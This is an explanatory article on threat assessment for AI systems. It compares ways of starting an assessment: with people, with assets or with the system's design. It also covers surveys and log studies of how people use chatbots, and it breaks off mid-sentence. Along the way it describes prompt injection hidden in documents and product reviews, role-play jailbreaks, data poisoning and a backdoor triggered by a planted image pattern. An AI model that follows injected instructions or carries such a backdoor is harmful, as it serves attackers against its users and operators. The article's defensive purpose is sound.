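# Human behaviour analysis as the first stage of threat assessment for AI systems

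## What is human behaviour analysis, and where does it come in a threat assessment?

In AI security, human behaviour analysis is the study of what the people around a system do, can do and are likely to do. It informs a threat assessment, in which analysts work out what could harm the system, who could cause that harm and how likely it is, before anyone chooses defences. Threat assessment comes from ordinary software security, where much the same work is more often called threat modelling. AI systems are also open to new kinds of attack, and several of these come through the same text box that customers and employees use every day. Partly for that reason, some analysts now study the people before they list the threats.

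### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

For a security analyst, an AI system includes more than its model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts the data, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the software around it. That software may give the model access to private records or connect it to tools that act in the world, such as one that sends email. Users see little of this beyond the interface, which may be a chat window or a channel through which other programs send requests. The system also includes people. In *AI_TAF* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to the trustworthiness of AI systems, the assessor maps human actors alongside datasets, algorithms and workflows.

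Five attacks come up repeatedly. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples from which a model learns. In evasion, an attacker changes an input to a finished model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers have made vision systems read stop signs as speed limit signs in this way. Model extraction means working out a model's parameters or internal design, typically by sending it many queries and studying the answers. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

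Each of these attacks requires a particular kind of access. To poison a model, an attacker must be able to influence its training data. This can be easier than it sounds, because some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains and replace their content. To jailbreak a model, an attacker only needs to be able to type prompts into it. Prompt injection can be indirect, in which case the attacker never contacts the system and only needs to edit a document or web page that the model will later read. An analyst therefore needs to know which people have which kinds of access to determine which attacks are possible against a given system.

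### The steps of an assessment

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, reduces an assessment to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did the job well enough.

To establish what the team is working on, the analyst decides which parts of the system to include and usually draws a data flow diagram, which shows what each part sends to the others. The analyst then goes through the diagram, lists threats, and estimates the likelihood and impact of each. Likelihood is the chance that the threat will occur, or its rank on a scale, and impact is how bad the result would be. The team then plans defences and checks for anything it has missed. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) applies all these steps to the staff who supervise an AI system, on the grounds that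 supervisors become a target themselves once a system's safety depends on them.

The order varies a little. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step method with its own software tool. The user estimates the size of the risk last, after choosing defences, because the aim is to measure the loss that could still occur with them in place. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Ross, 2012), NIST's general guide for all information systems, divides the work more broadly into preparing the assessment, conducting it and keeping it up to date.

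Studying people before listing threats produces a record of who interacts with the system, what each group does with it, and what each group could do to it. AI_TAF includes a small example of a chatbot for an online shop, which answers customers' questions, processes orders and gives troubleshooting advice. A single administrator runs it. With some invented details about the shop, the record might begin like this.

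| Who touches the chatbot | What they normally do | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Ask about orders; upload photographs of faulty goods | Type or upload text that overrides the shop's instructions; act on a wrong answer about a refund |
| The administrator | Edits the help pages that the chatbot reads; changes its settings | Publish a false refund rule, by mistake or on purpose; switch off a check that slows her down |
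| Suppliers of the model and its add-ons | Send updates | Deliver a model or add-on that someone has tampered with |
| Authors of outside web pages that the chatbot reads | Write product descriptions and reviews | Hide instructions to the chatbot in a page |

The right-hand column is nearly a draft of the threat list. The middle column will help later, when someone has to decide whether a strange request is an attack or just comes from an upset customer. The authors in the bottom row have no account with the shop and may not know that the chatbot exists, so an analyst who counts only people with a login will leave them out. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) turns this into a general rule that testers should document what each adversary can influence (prompts, uploaded files, web pages, logs, feedback, training data) with the same care they already give to login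 status and network access.

None of this yet shows how likely a threat is. A supplier's ability to deliver a tampered model is no evidence that any supplier will. To go further with a hostile source, the analyst describes its capability, intent and targeting (whom it tends to go after), according to *Threat Source and Event Identification*, The Art of Service's summary of the NIST guide. The analyst can take capability from the table but needs other evidence for intent and targeting.

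### Users, operators and attackers

A user is a person who uses the AI system for its intended service, carefully or not. An operator builds, configures, runs or supervises it. An attacker deliberately harms or misuses it, and may be one person or a group.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses finer categories. It divides operators in the broad sense into developers, system operators and data custodians, who control permissions over the data and its integrity. It also lists end-users and "affected entities", who need not interact with the system at all. The list omits attackers because its purpose is to assign duties, and a standard cannot assign duties to attackers. ETSI notes that one organisation can hold several roles, so a company that both builds and deploys a model is a developer and a system operator.

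The same goes for individuals. An imaginary claims clerk at an insurance company is a user when she asks the company's AI assistant to summarise a policy. She becomes an operator when her manager puts her in charge of the documents the assistant searches for its answers. If she later adds a sentence to one of those documents telling the assistant to recommend payment on any claim that comes through her cousin's garage, she becomes an attacker using indirect prompt injection. She is also then an insider, the usual term for someone with legitimate access who causes harm, deliberately or through carelessness.

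Her account, her permissions and the screen in front of her did not change between spring and autumn. "User", "operator" and "attacker" describe what someone is doing with the system at a given time, and an analyst who treats them as three separate populations will tend to look for attackers only outside the organisation. In NIST's vocabulary, too, a user can be an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues define a "direct prompting attack", the family that includes jailbreaks, as an attack by the system's primary user.

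### Error, careless shortcut and deliberate harm

Suppose the insurer later finds a false payment rule in the clerk's documents. She may have planted it, or she may have mistyped a figure, or pasted in last year's rules and skipped the required second reading because forty other documents were waiting. In each case, the assistant gives the same bad advice and the log shows the same edit under her name.

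The three explanations call for different evidence. An error is a slip by someone who was trying to do the task correctly, and an analyst can learn about errors by watching people work and recording where they go wrong. Someone who takes a careless shortcut knowingly breaks a rule but means no harm. To find shortcuts, an analyst can compare the written procedure with the logs and then ask staff why they skip the step, preferably after promising that no one will get into trouble for answering. Interviews are a poor way to find deliberate harm, because the person who did it has good reason to lie. Access records, past incidents and some idea of who would gain are more useful. The remedies also differ, since a clearer form helps with typing errors and a faster second reading helps with shortcuts. Neither would have stopped the clerk from helping her cousin, though a rule that no one may change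 a payment document alone might have.

The NIST guide, as summarised by The Art of Service, separates adversarial sources of threat from accidental ones, which include mistakes by ordinary users and by staff with special privileges. Shortcuts do not fit neatly into either category, because the person intends the act but not the harm. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also separates motivated adversaries from accidental misuse, and describes how accidents tend to happen with AI. People treat an output as expert judgement when it is closer to a likely guess. They use it in settings the system was not designed for, or assume that safeguards exist where there are none. They also accept wrong answers, typically because the system's design makes errors hard to spot.

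An analyst who works only from a catalogue of attacks will miss all of this. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy excludes failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy. *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (Polemi, Praça and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main AI risk frameworks and standards and concludes that existing work neglects human factors and proposes no measures for threats of human origin. Because it is a review of documents, it establishes that the guidance has a gap but not how much harm has resulted.

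### Systems that take instructions in ordinary language

People have always been part of security, and bank clerks were bending rules for relatives long before there were computers. But a person can now do more to a system just by writing to it.

If a customer types "give me a full refund" into the address field of a conventional order form, the program treats the words as data rather than a command. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any document it has looked up as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database. Microsoft adds that developers optimise these models to be helpful and compliant, which makes them easier to manipulate.

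An attack may therefore need no technical skill. A person can attempt a jailbreak by asking the model to play a character in a story. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "black-box" for attacks by people who know little or nothing about a system's internals, and consider them the most practical kind because the attacker works through interfaces built for normal use. Skill matters more in "white-box" attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model and its training data, and far fewer people can mount them. But if assessors begin by asking who has the expertise to attack a chatbot, they will rule out too many people.

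Normal use and abuse can look alike. A nurse checking a prescription and a person planning a poisoning may ask about the same dose of the same drug in the same words. Someone breaking into a conventional system often leaves traces that ordinary customers do not, such as a run of failed logins or a malformed request. A single prompt may contain no such trace, so the analyst has to look at its context: who usually asks such things, how often, and what they do next. This takes knowledge of ordinary behaviour, which is why Microsoft puts how users actually interact with the system first among the things a team needs to understand about it. The users' language also matters, because models perform less predictably in languages for which developers had little training data. The same harmless question may therefore go wrong for one group of customers and not for another.

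### How standard is the people-first order?

Only some frameworks make the study of people a first stage, and AI_TAF is a clear example. In its first phase, the assessor draws up a "user model" of the teams responsible for each part of the system and rates those teams. Organisations with good intelligence about likely attackers can choose to rate them too. The same phase also covers the system's purpose, its assets (anything worth protecting, such as training data or user records) and its existing defences, so the study of people is only one part of it. The assessor lists the threats in the second phase.

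No general standard requires a threat assessment to begin with human behaviour analysis. ETSI requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and names attacks they should cover, such as data poisoning, but it does not require them to study people first. A No Starch Press chapter on practical AI security gives the typical sequence as system boundaries, assets, data flows and then threats. Microsoft tells teams to start with assets. The best starting point is still disputed, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto does not favour one. It states that there is no single ideal view of a system and warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques.

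A threat assessment that starts with something other than human behaviour can still consider it later. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues for beginning with assets, but describes it as common practice to work through a system from the position of several adversaries, each with a different level of access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds support for studying adversaries in ISO 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, under which identifying a risk includes understanding where it comes from and how it might unfold. On that reading, reasoning about attackers is part of any proper assessment, though current frameworks for evaluating AI have only begun to include it and do so unsystematically. The standard's definition gives a reason to study people before the threat list is final, but it doesn't require studying them first.

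## Should a threat assessment begin with people, with assets or with the system's design?

The argument over where to start is older than today's AI systems. *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, a chapter from a textbook by the former Microsoft security specialist Adam Shostack, describes three strategies, which focus on assets, attackers and software. Human behaviour analysis is wider than a focus on attackers because it also covers users and operators. This difference matters because most objections to starting with people are objections to asking engineers to imagine attackers.

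### The case for people

Advocates of starting with people argue mainly that other assessments neglect human factors. Polemi and colleagues, whose review found this neglect, add that the frameworks from NIST, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the research organisation MITRE often overlook the psychology and behaviour of attackers. They also want assessors to look at the security staff who work with AI tools, including how far they trust the tools and how well they keep track of events while switching between tasks. They propose a "socio-technical profile" that records an attacker's technical skills, social abilities, moral outlook and motives, and a similar profile of the defender. They mention early research in which such profiles made estimates of vulnerability more accurate, but don't say by how much.

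A voting machine provides a more concrete argument for beginning with people. Mead (2017), in *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)*, a course from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the people who might attack an electronic voting system, including voters, election officials and the manufacturer's own engineers, before turning to its flaws. One flaw is that the machine stored votes in the order people cast them. The risk is easy to miss without considering the poll workers, who can watch voters come in and could match names to votes.

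In *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026) focus more on mistakes than on malice. They say that the usual security methods are based on the assumption that human behaviour stays fairly stable, even though an attack changes how people behave. In their example, an operator faces a burst of alarms during a suspected intrusion. Security alerts and ordinary equipment alarms look the same on the screen and the operator is short of time, so the likely mistake is to misread the pattern and start the incident response too late. Their resulting design requirement is that the system must make security-critical alerts look different and keep escalating them until someone acknowledges them. An analyst with only a network diagram would see that every alarm arrived correctly and find nothing wrong. The scenario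 is invented, and Thron and colleagues leave testing in real operations to future work.

### The case for the system's design

Shostack objects to starting with attackers on practical grounds. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he points out that most people do not know what an attacker cares about or how one approaches a problem, so telling them to think like one gives them nothing to reason from. He compares it to telling someone who has never planned a menu to think like a professional chef. He would have engineers start with their own software, because they know it.

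The argument grew out of Microsoft's practice of having product teams do their own threat modelling so that everyone would think about security early. According to Microsoft's *the trouble with threat modeling* (2007), the instructions had to be very prescriptive because the work was not left to a central group of experts. Some people are great at thinking like an attacker and others have trouble with it.

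Shostack later added that even professionals misjudge other people. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he cites President Obama's remark that tribal division in Libya was greater than American analysts had expected. Those analysts had vast resources and were studying a society that was not trying to hide. A product team guessing at the priorities of a foreign military's hackers has neither advantage. Shostack accepts that defenders should pay attention to what real attackers do, and objects only to the idea that they need to see the world as attackers do. His objection does not apply to much of human behaviour analysis, such as reading logs of what customers type into a chatbot.

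STRIDE is the best-known method that starts from the design. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and checks each part of it for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, dates STRIDE to 1999 and describes it as fairly easy to apply, but slow and prone to give different results when different analysts use it. For the online shop's chatbot, an analyst checking the arrow from the help pages to the model for tampering could find, without imagining anyone with a grudge, that someone could insert a false refund rule.

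Designers who have diagrammed a system may still not want to find faults in it, a problem that John Kelsey, a former security consultant, raised in a comment under Shostack's 2008 post. He wrote that designers tend to like their systems and spend their time on reasons why attacks are impossible. He often found serious problems just by sitting with a designer and asking why he couldn't do this or that, and the designer usually had all the information needed to find them alone. This is a good argument for a hostile attitude but a weaker one for studying attackers, since Kelsey's questions required no knowledge of any particular attacker.

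Language models create a different problem for STRIDE. Someone who hides an instruction to the shop's chatbot in a product review has not impersonated anyone or tampered with anything, because anyone may post a review. The threat belongs under elevation of privilege, since a stranger is giving orders to the shop's software. But an analyst will put it there only if she already knows that the model may treat a review as a command, because the diagram shows only an arrow carrying text.

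### The case for assets

Microsoft's *Security Briefs* compares asset-driven analysis to thinking about what you want to protect in your house. The team lists what is valuable and then considers how an attacker might get at it. The article warns against treating every element of the diagram as an asset and reserves the word for things an attacker wants to read, alter or disable. By that definition, a team needs some idea of what attackers want before it can finish its list of assets.

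*Threat Modeling for AI*, by three authors at Intel, argues for starting with assets instead of reviewing attacks one at a time. In such a review, a team takes a known attack, works out whether each step could happen in its product, and then moves on to the next attack. The Intel team argues that this method cannot keep up with new attacks, and that it fails when a company uses someone else's model and cannot see how the supplier trained it. Neither objection is aimed at studying users or operators.

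The method sorts what there is to protect into eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- details that explain an output, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate
- the criteria for validating or monitoring the model
- the results of that validation or monitoring

It also replaces the usual categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability with nine capabilities that an adversary might have over an asset. Four are degrees of reading, four are degrees of writing, and one is the power to withhold the asset. The writing capability that matters most for AI is "contribute", which lets someone add to an asset without being able to read the rest of it, as the person who writes the product review can.

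The work then goes as follows.

1. For each stage of the system's life, from collecting data to running the finished model, the team lists the assets and records which capabilities each weakness in its own product would give an adversary.
2. For components from outside, such as a pre-trained model, the team records what an adversary may already have been able to do to them. It justifies each assumption with evidence such as the supplier's reputation or records of the component's origin.
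3. The team breaks each known attack down into the assets it involves and the least capability it requires over each.
4. The team compares the two sets of records. An attack is in scope if the weaknesses and assumptions together supply everything it requires.
5. The team chooses defences.

An image classifier that screens online advertisements for extremist content could be the target of a backdoor attack. The attacker plants a faint visual pattern in training images labelled "benign", so that the trained classifier will pass any advertisement that carries the pattern. The attack works only if the attacker can both contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the advertisements that the classifier later sees.

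The method is meant to cope with new attacks by keeping those two sets of records separate. What an adversary could do to the product does not depend on any particular attack, so when a researcher publishes a new one, the team breaks it down once and checks it against the existing record instead of analysing the whole product again. The team can also reuse the breakdown for its other products. This works as long as the new attack uses an asset and a capability that the team has written down. If the team never thought of a tool's description as part of the model's input, it will have no entry to match. The paper illustrates the method on a company's document-search assistant and a coding agent, but does not measure whether teams that use it catch new attacks sooner.

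Even here, the analysis needs facts about people. The Intel team notes that the backdoor attack fails if the adversary is not allowed to buy advertising space or cannot afford it. A description of the likely attackers would help an analyst judge whether either condition applies, which the list of assets cannot do.

ThreatFinderAI, a tool built by von der Assen and colleagues, starts from both assets and the system's design. The user names a key asset and the property to protect, then draws the system's architecture. The software identifies the assets in the drawing and looks up matching threats in published catalogues. Von der Assen and colleagues tried it at a legal advice company that was considering using a language model to draft its objection letters. The company chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the key property. It treated errors in the letters as less critical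 because an adviser would check each one by hand. This is a prediction about human behaviour, and the published case study does not describe anyone testing it. An adviser who has approved two hundred good letters in a row may well read the next one less closely. Thron and colleagues say security analysts ignore this sort of change.

### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

Experiments can test parts of this dispute by comparing how many real threats teams find from each starting point, how many false ones they report, and how consistent the results are between teams. The Software Engineering Institute ran such a study in 2015 and 2016, comparing STRIDE with two methods that focus on the attacker.

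Security Cards is a deck of cards from the University of Washington for brainstorming threats to a system. Each card names a topic under one of four headings: human impact, adversary's motivations, adversary's resources and adversary's methods. Participants sort the cards by how relevant and risky each topic is for their system.

In Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, a team invents an unwelcome user with a motivation, goals and skills, then writes misuse cases, which are short accounts of how that person could use the system to cause harm. One example is "Mike", a bitter former contractor who uses stolen radio equipment to make a town's pumping stations release sewage. Mike represents a real man, Vitek Boden, who was convicted over sewage spills in Queensland, Australia, in 2000.

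*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes the study's set-up. More than 250 people took part, from novices in software and security to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one of two systems, an aircraft maintenance application or a group of drones, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers compared the threats the teams identified with a list professionals had drawn up. The table combines Mead's team numbers with the findings in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*.

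| Method | Teams | Threats found | False positives | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Depended on the team's make-up and background | Not many | Low |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all types, counting all teams together | Many | Low |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | Only some types | Fewer | Highest |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. This may matter more than the ranking to anyone planning an assessment, because a single team using any one of the three methods will probably miss more than half of the threats.

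The results don't fit Shostack's position well. If imagining attackers gave ordinary engineers nothing to work from, the Persona non Grata teams' results should have varied widely, but these teams agreed with each other best. A short template seems to be enough to make the exercise workable. STRIDE is the most recipe-like of the three methods, yet its results varied with who was on the team. Still, the Persona non Grata teams may have agreed because they all thought of the same few villains. In a follow-up, 108 students in teams of three or four invented personas who might attack a drone system. The published examples include an angry engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, and a world-famous hacker who wants recognition. Most people would come up with these characters, which fits with the method's narrow coverage.

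The study has several weaknesses as a test of the three positions. It dealt with the early stages of development, while Mead notes that STRIDE is meant for slightly later, when data flow diagrams exist. The count of false positives depends on the professionals' list, and Mead acknowledges that threats missing from that list may only have been unusual, so some of the many "errors" under Security Cards could have been good ideas. None of the three methods starts from assets. The teams did not study real users or operators, so the experiment compares ways of imagining attackers with a way of reading a diagram and does not test human behaviour analysis based on interviews or logs.

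A Software Engineering Institute survey of twelve threat modelling methods rates STRIDE as producing fairly few false positives but missing fairly many threats. It does not recommend any method over the others. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE and counted the valid, false and overlooked threats. They knew of no earlier study that had quantified the method's cost and effectiveness. The students used only STRIDE, so the experiment does not show how it compares with methods that start with people or assets.

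The analysts' experience may matter as much as the method. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes an industry test in which 25 practitioners used Center of Gravity, a technique from military planning. Their results were highly accurate, as in other studies with experts. Results from professionals do little to address Shostack's worry about people who are not experts.

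### From drones to AI systems

A test on aircraft software and drones is mainly evidence about the people doing the assessment. Personas can narrow a team's attention and a deck of cards can widen it, and there is no obvious reason why either effect would disappear when the system is a chatbot. The scores for threats found are a much less reliable guide to chatbots. The professionals who wrote the reference list were working with a familiar kind of system, while a team assessing a language model may not know that a product review can act as a command. The drone exercise also had no equivalent of the chatbot's ordinary customers, who can cause harm by believing a wrong answer.

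Evidence from AI systems is thinner. Mead suggested in 2021 that future research could compare several methods on systems with machine learning. Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI on a real AI system, a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts first surveyed reports and papers and found 44 threats. Seven people with no cybersecurity background then used ThreatFinderAI on the same architecture, and four of them identified all the relevant threats. One of the four was a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI.

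This result is encouraging for Shostack's non-expert engineers, but it is weak evidence about which starting point is best, because nobody in the test used a rival method. The tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found, so participants had to pick out the more relevant threats from a list rather than think of them themselves. They would not have been marked down for missing a threat that was absent from both the catalogue and the experts' model.

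### Mixed methods

The Software Engineering Institute responded to its own results by combining the methods into a hybrid. The team first agrees on the system's purpose, assets and security goals. Users or purchasers, developers and security experts then brainstorm with the Security Cards, without excluding ideas that seem unlikely. Next they describe the personae non gratae who might attack, and drop those who are implausible or have no realistic way in. They write misuse cases for each one that remains and record the actor, purpose, target, action, result, severity and type of threat, before a formal risk assessment.

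Much of this mixed approach answers the objections. Question cards help engineers who cannot think like an attacker, the wide brainstorm makes up for the narrowness of personas, and the pruning should remove many of the false positives that the cards produce. *Threat Modeling for AI* also recommends combining methods, and predicts that defenders will gain most from using its asset records together with catalogues of attacks.

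Pruning is the method's weak point, particularly for AI. When a team drops the personas it finds unlikely, it relies on the judgement about other people that Shostack distrusts. If it crosses out a bored teenager for lack of technical skill, it removes someone who could still jailbreak a chatbot. The institute saw the general risk and suggested checking whether the discarded items matched real threats. Its larger trial, on a medium-sized real project, did not settle the matter. The team tailored the method to the project managers' interests, and according to Mead, no more general conclusions could be drawn from that case.

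The hybrid also does little about honest mistakes, because every entry in its final record begins with an actor who has a hostile purpose. The record would therefore omit the shop's administrator who publishes last year's refund rule by accident. Thron and colleagues' method would cover her mistake, since it uses working conditions to identify likely errors and then derives design requirements from them. A team that wanted to cover both hostile acts and mistakes would have to do both kinds of work, and a shop with a single administrator may not have time for that.

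## How do analysts find out what ordinary users do?

The teams in the Software Engineering Institute's study worked with people they had imagined. If an AI system is already running, analysts can get evidence from its real users by asking them, watching them or reading what they typed. Each method comes closer to real behaviour than the one before it and intrudes more on the people studied.

### Asking people

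Interviews are the best way to learn why people do something. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), based on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, describes people who secretly used generative AI at companies that had banned it. They did not want to lose the productivity it gave them, and some felt they had no choice. They were careful to leave no AI-generated material that could get them into trouble. One participant, who sometimes supervised other employees, had knowingly ignored such use. The interviews reveal a threat that the logs of an approved system would never show, because the work goes to an outside service through an account the company does not know about. They also suggest that a stricter ban would do little good. A handful of interviews cannot show how common this secret use is.

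Analysts can use surveys to estimate what ordinary users do. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these regular users formed the final sample. They answered questions about, for example, whether they gave the chatbot material that someone else had made and which other programs it could access. Up to a third reported habits that could enable an attack.

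People may try to jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the term, so Grosse and Ebert asked in steps whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway, and why. About a quarter of respondents had tried, often out of curiosity or for fun. An analyst who assumes that every jailbreak attempt comes from an attacker will therefore misclassify many ordinary users.

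Surveys still record only what people say about themselves. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, point to the problems of faulty memory, short questionnaires and the growing number of AI chatbots that answer in place of people.

### Watching people

Analysts can watch people work to see steps they would not think to mention, such as pasting in a whole email to ask about one sentence. Analysts can also plant a wrong answer and see who notices. The legal advice company that relied on its advisers to catch errors in AI-drafted letters could have tested that assumption this way.

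Observation is slow, though, and people may be more careful when someone is watching. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a small group of students used a simulated chatbot with built-in privacy tools and answered questions about their habits before and after. Three students already used temporary chats, and two deleted their chat histories. One liked the tool for censoring sensitive information, but would use it only if it worked with every chatbot or came with one they already used. A simulation like this shows how people react to a safeguard, but not what they paste into a real chatbot under a deadline.

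### Reading the logs

Usage logs record what people typed, but a large service produces far too many conversations for anyone to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant, Claude. In a research run, Clio works as follows.

1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
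2. **Remove private details.** The model's instructions tell it to leave identifying information out of its answers.
3. **Group.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm groups answers with similar numbers. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. **Label.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private. Clio then sorts the groups under broader headings.
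5. **Review.** Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by language, for example, or by how often Claude refused.

A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, and Anthropic estimates in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that about 10% of those on Claude.ai span several topics, although Clio puts each in only one group. In an earlier manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description.

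A bigger problem for threat assessment is that the size of a group is a poor guide to how common a behaviour is. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and that the labels tend to overstate harm. If researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there isn't one. The 94% figure also covers only Clio's accuracy on topics, not its accuracy in judging how Claude behaved or how a user felt. An analyst can use a group to add a threat to the list, but should count cases using fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", before estimating the threat's likelihood.

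Clio found misuse that was hard to see in single conversations. In one large group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but authorised staff investigated the accounts, found they were coordinated and removed them. Clio also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's automatic safety filters, which had flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The false alarms show analysts which ordinary requests look like attacks.

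Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot show what a user intended or what they did after the conversation.

### Newer log studies

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), conversations could end up in misleading categories if questions were poorly worded, and the errors were hard to catch because no one could read the original conversations. Logs also provide little evidence of users' motives, so Anthropic uses an AI to interview people and may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

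OpenAI (2026) regularly publishes statistics on ChatGPT, called Signals. Automatic classifiers sort messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing a view. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. The data leave out enterprise accounts and probably underrepresent business use, so a company could learn little about its own staff from them.

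At Google, Tucker-Ray and colleagues analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. They rated them on 21 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user asked to remove a person from a picture. This kind of baseline can keep an analyst from mistaking a common request for a sign of abuse. But the researchers dropped conversations they could not categorise and groups of fewer than 50. Among recreational uses, they kept only those that matched known social media trends. The excluded conversations could easily have included a new form of abuse.

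Researchers outside the companies can ask users to donate their histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), participants uploaded their complete ChatGPT histories after a script on their devices had removed names and contact details. Donated histories let researchers study the messages themselves, including rare ones. But people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

### Habits that create exposure

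Donated histories are also the best evidence of what people tell chatbots. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a lower rate among different participants, with personal data in 22% of conversation turns and 35% of conversations. Much of this information would do little damage if it leaked, since Zaman and Garimella count even "I'm a 22-year-old student". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) better shows how common serious disclosures are. Of 179,057 ChatGPT conversation logs, about 79% disclosed nothing about health, while 3.62%, or roughly 6,500, exposed highly sensitive matters such as clinical histories or stigmatised conditions.

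Most of Grosse and Ebert's respondents, by contrast, said they did not share sensitive data. The studies covered different people and used different definitions, so the gap does not prove that anyone lied. Someone who would never type a password into an AI system may not think of her divorce as sensitive data. Analysts who rely on surveys should therefore ask about specific kinds of information.

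Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that Harmonic Security, a security vendor, measured disclosure at work by sampling a million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files from April to June 2025. The company found sensitive data in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files. Vendors gain from alarming figures, but the difference between files and prompts still suggests that a team with limited time should look at uploads first.

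Security specialists use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that employees use without approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The paper also cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used it. Since so many people avoided revealing their use, the 44% figure may well be too low.

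Most measurements of shadow AI come from vendors. Akamai, a network security company, reports that nearly half of AI interactions in enterprises go through personal accounts, and that the heaviest 5% of users create a disproportionate share of the exposure. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which looks at critical infrastructure, notes that unapproved tools often stay in use for long periods. The logs of a company's own assistant don't include any of this activity, so analysts also need network records or interviews.

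There is less evidence on whether people trust wrong answers. The Stanford group found that more than half of the Claude conversations in its sample involved consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. People usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. That habit is mildly reassuring, but someone can improve the tone of a letter without noticing that it contains a false refund rule. The study shows that errors could often matter, but it didn't measure how often people believe them.

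Most of the evidence on permissions is about attitudes. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or devices, even in exchange for premium features. People may choose differently when an assistant offers to organise their inbox. A company can count the permissions its own staff have granted in the assistant's settings.

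### From an observation to a misuse case

A persona turns findings like these into an invented individual who stands for a group. Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example examines a month of logs from its AI assistant. Claims staff uploaded 900 repair estimates as PDFs, nearly all from outside garages. In interviews, staff explain that they ask for a summary first because the estimates are long. The settings show that most of them have connected the assistant to their email. The analyst might write:

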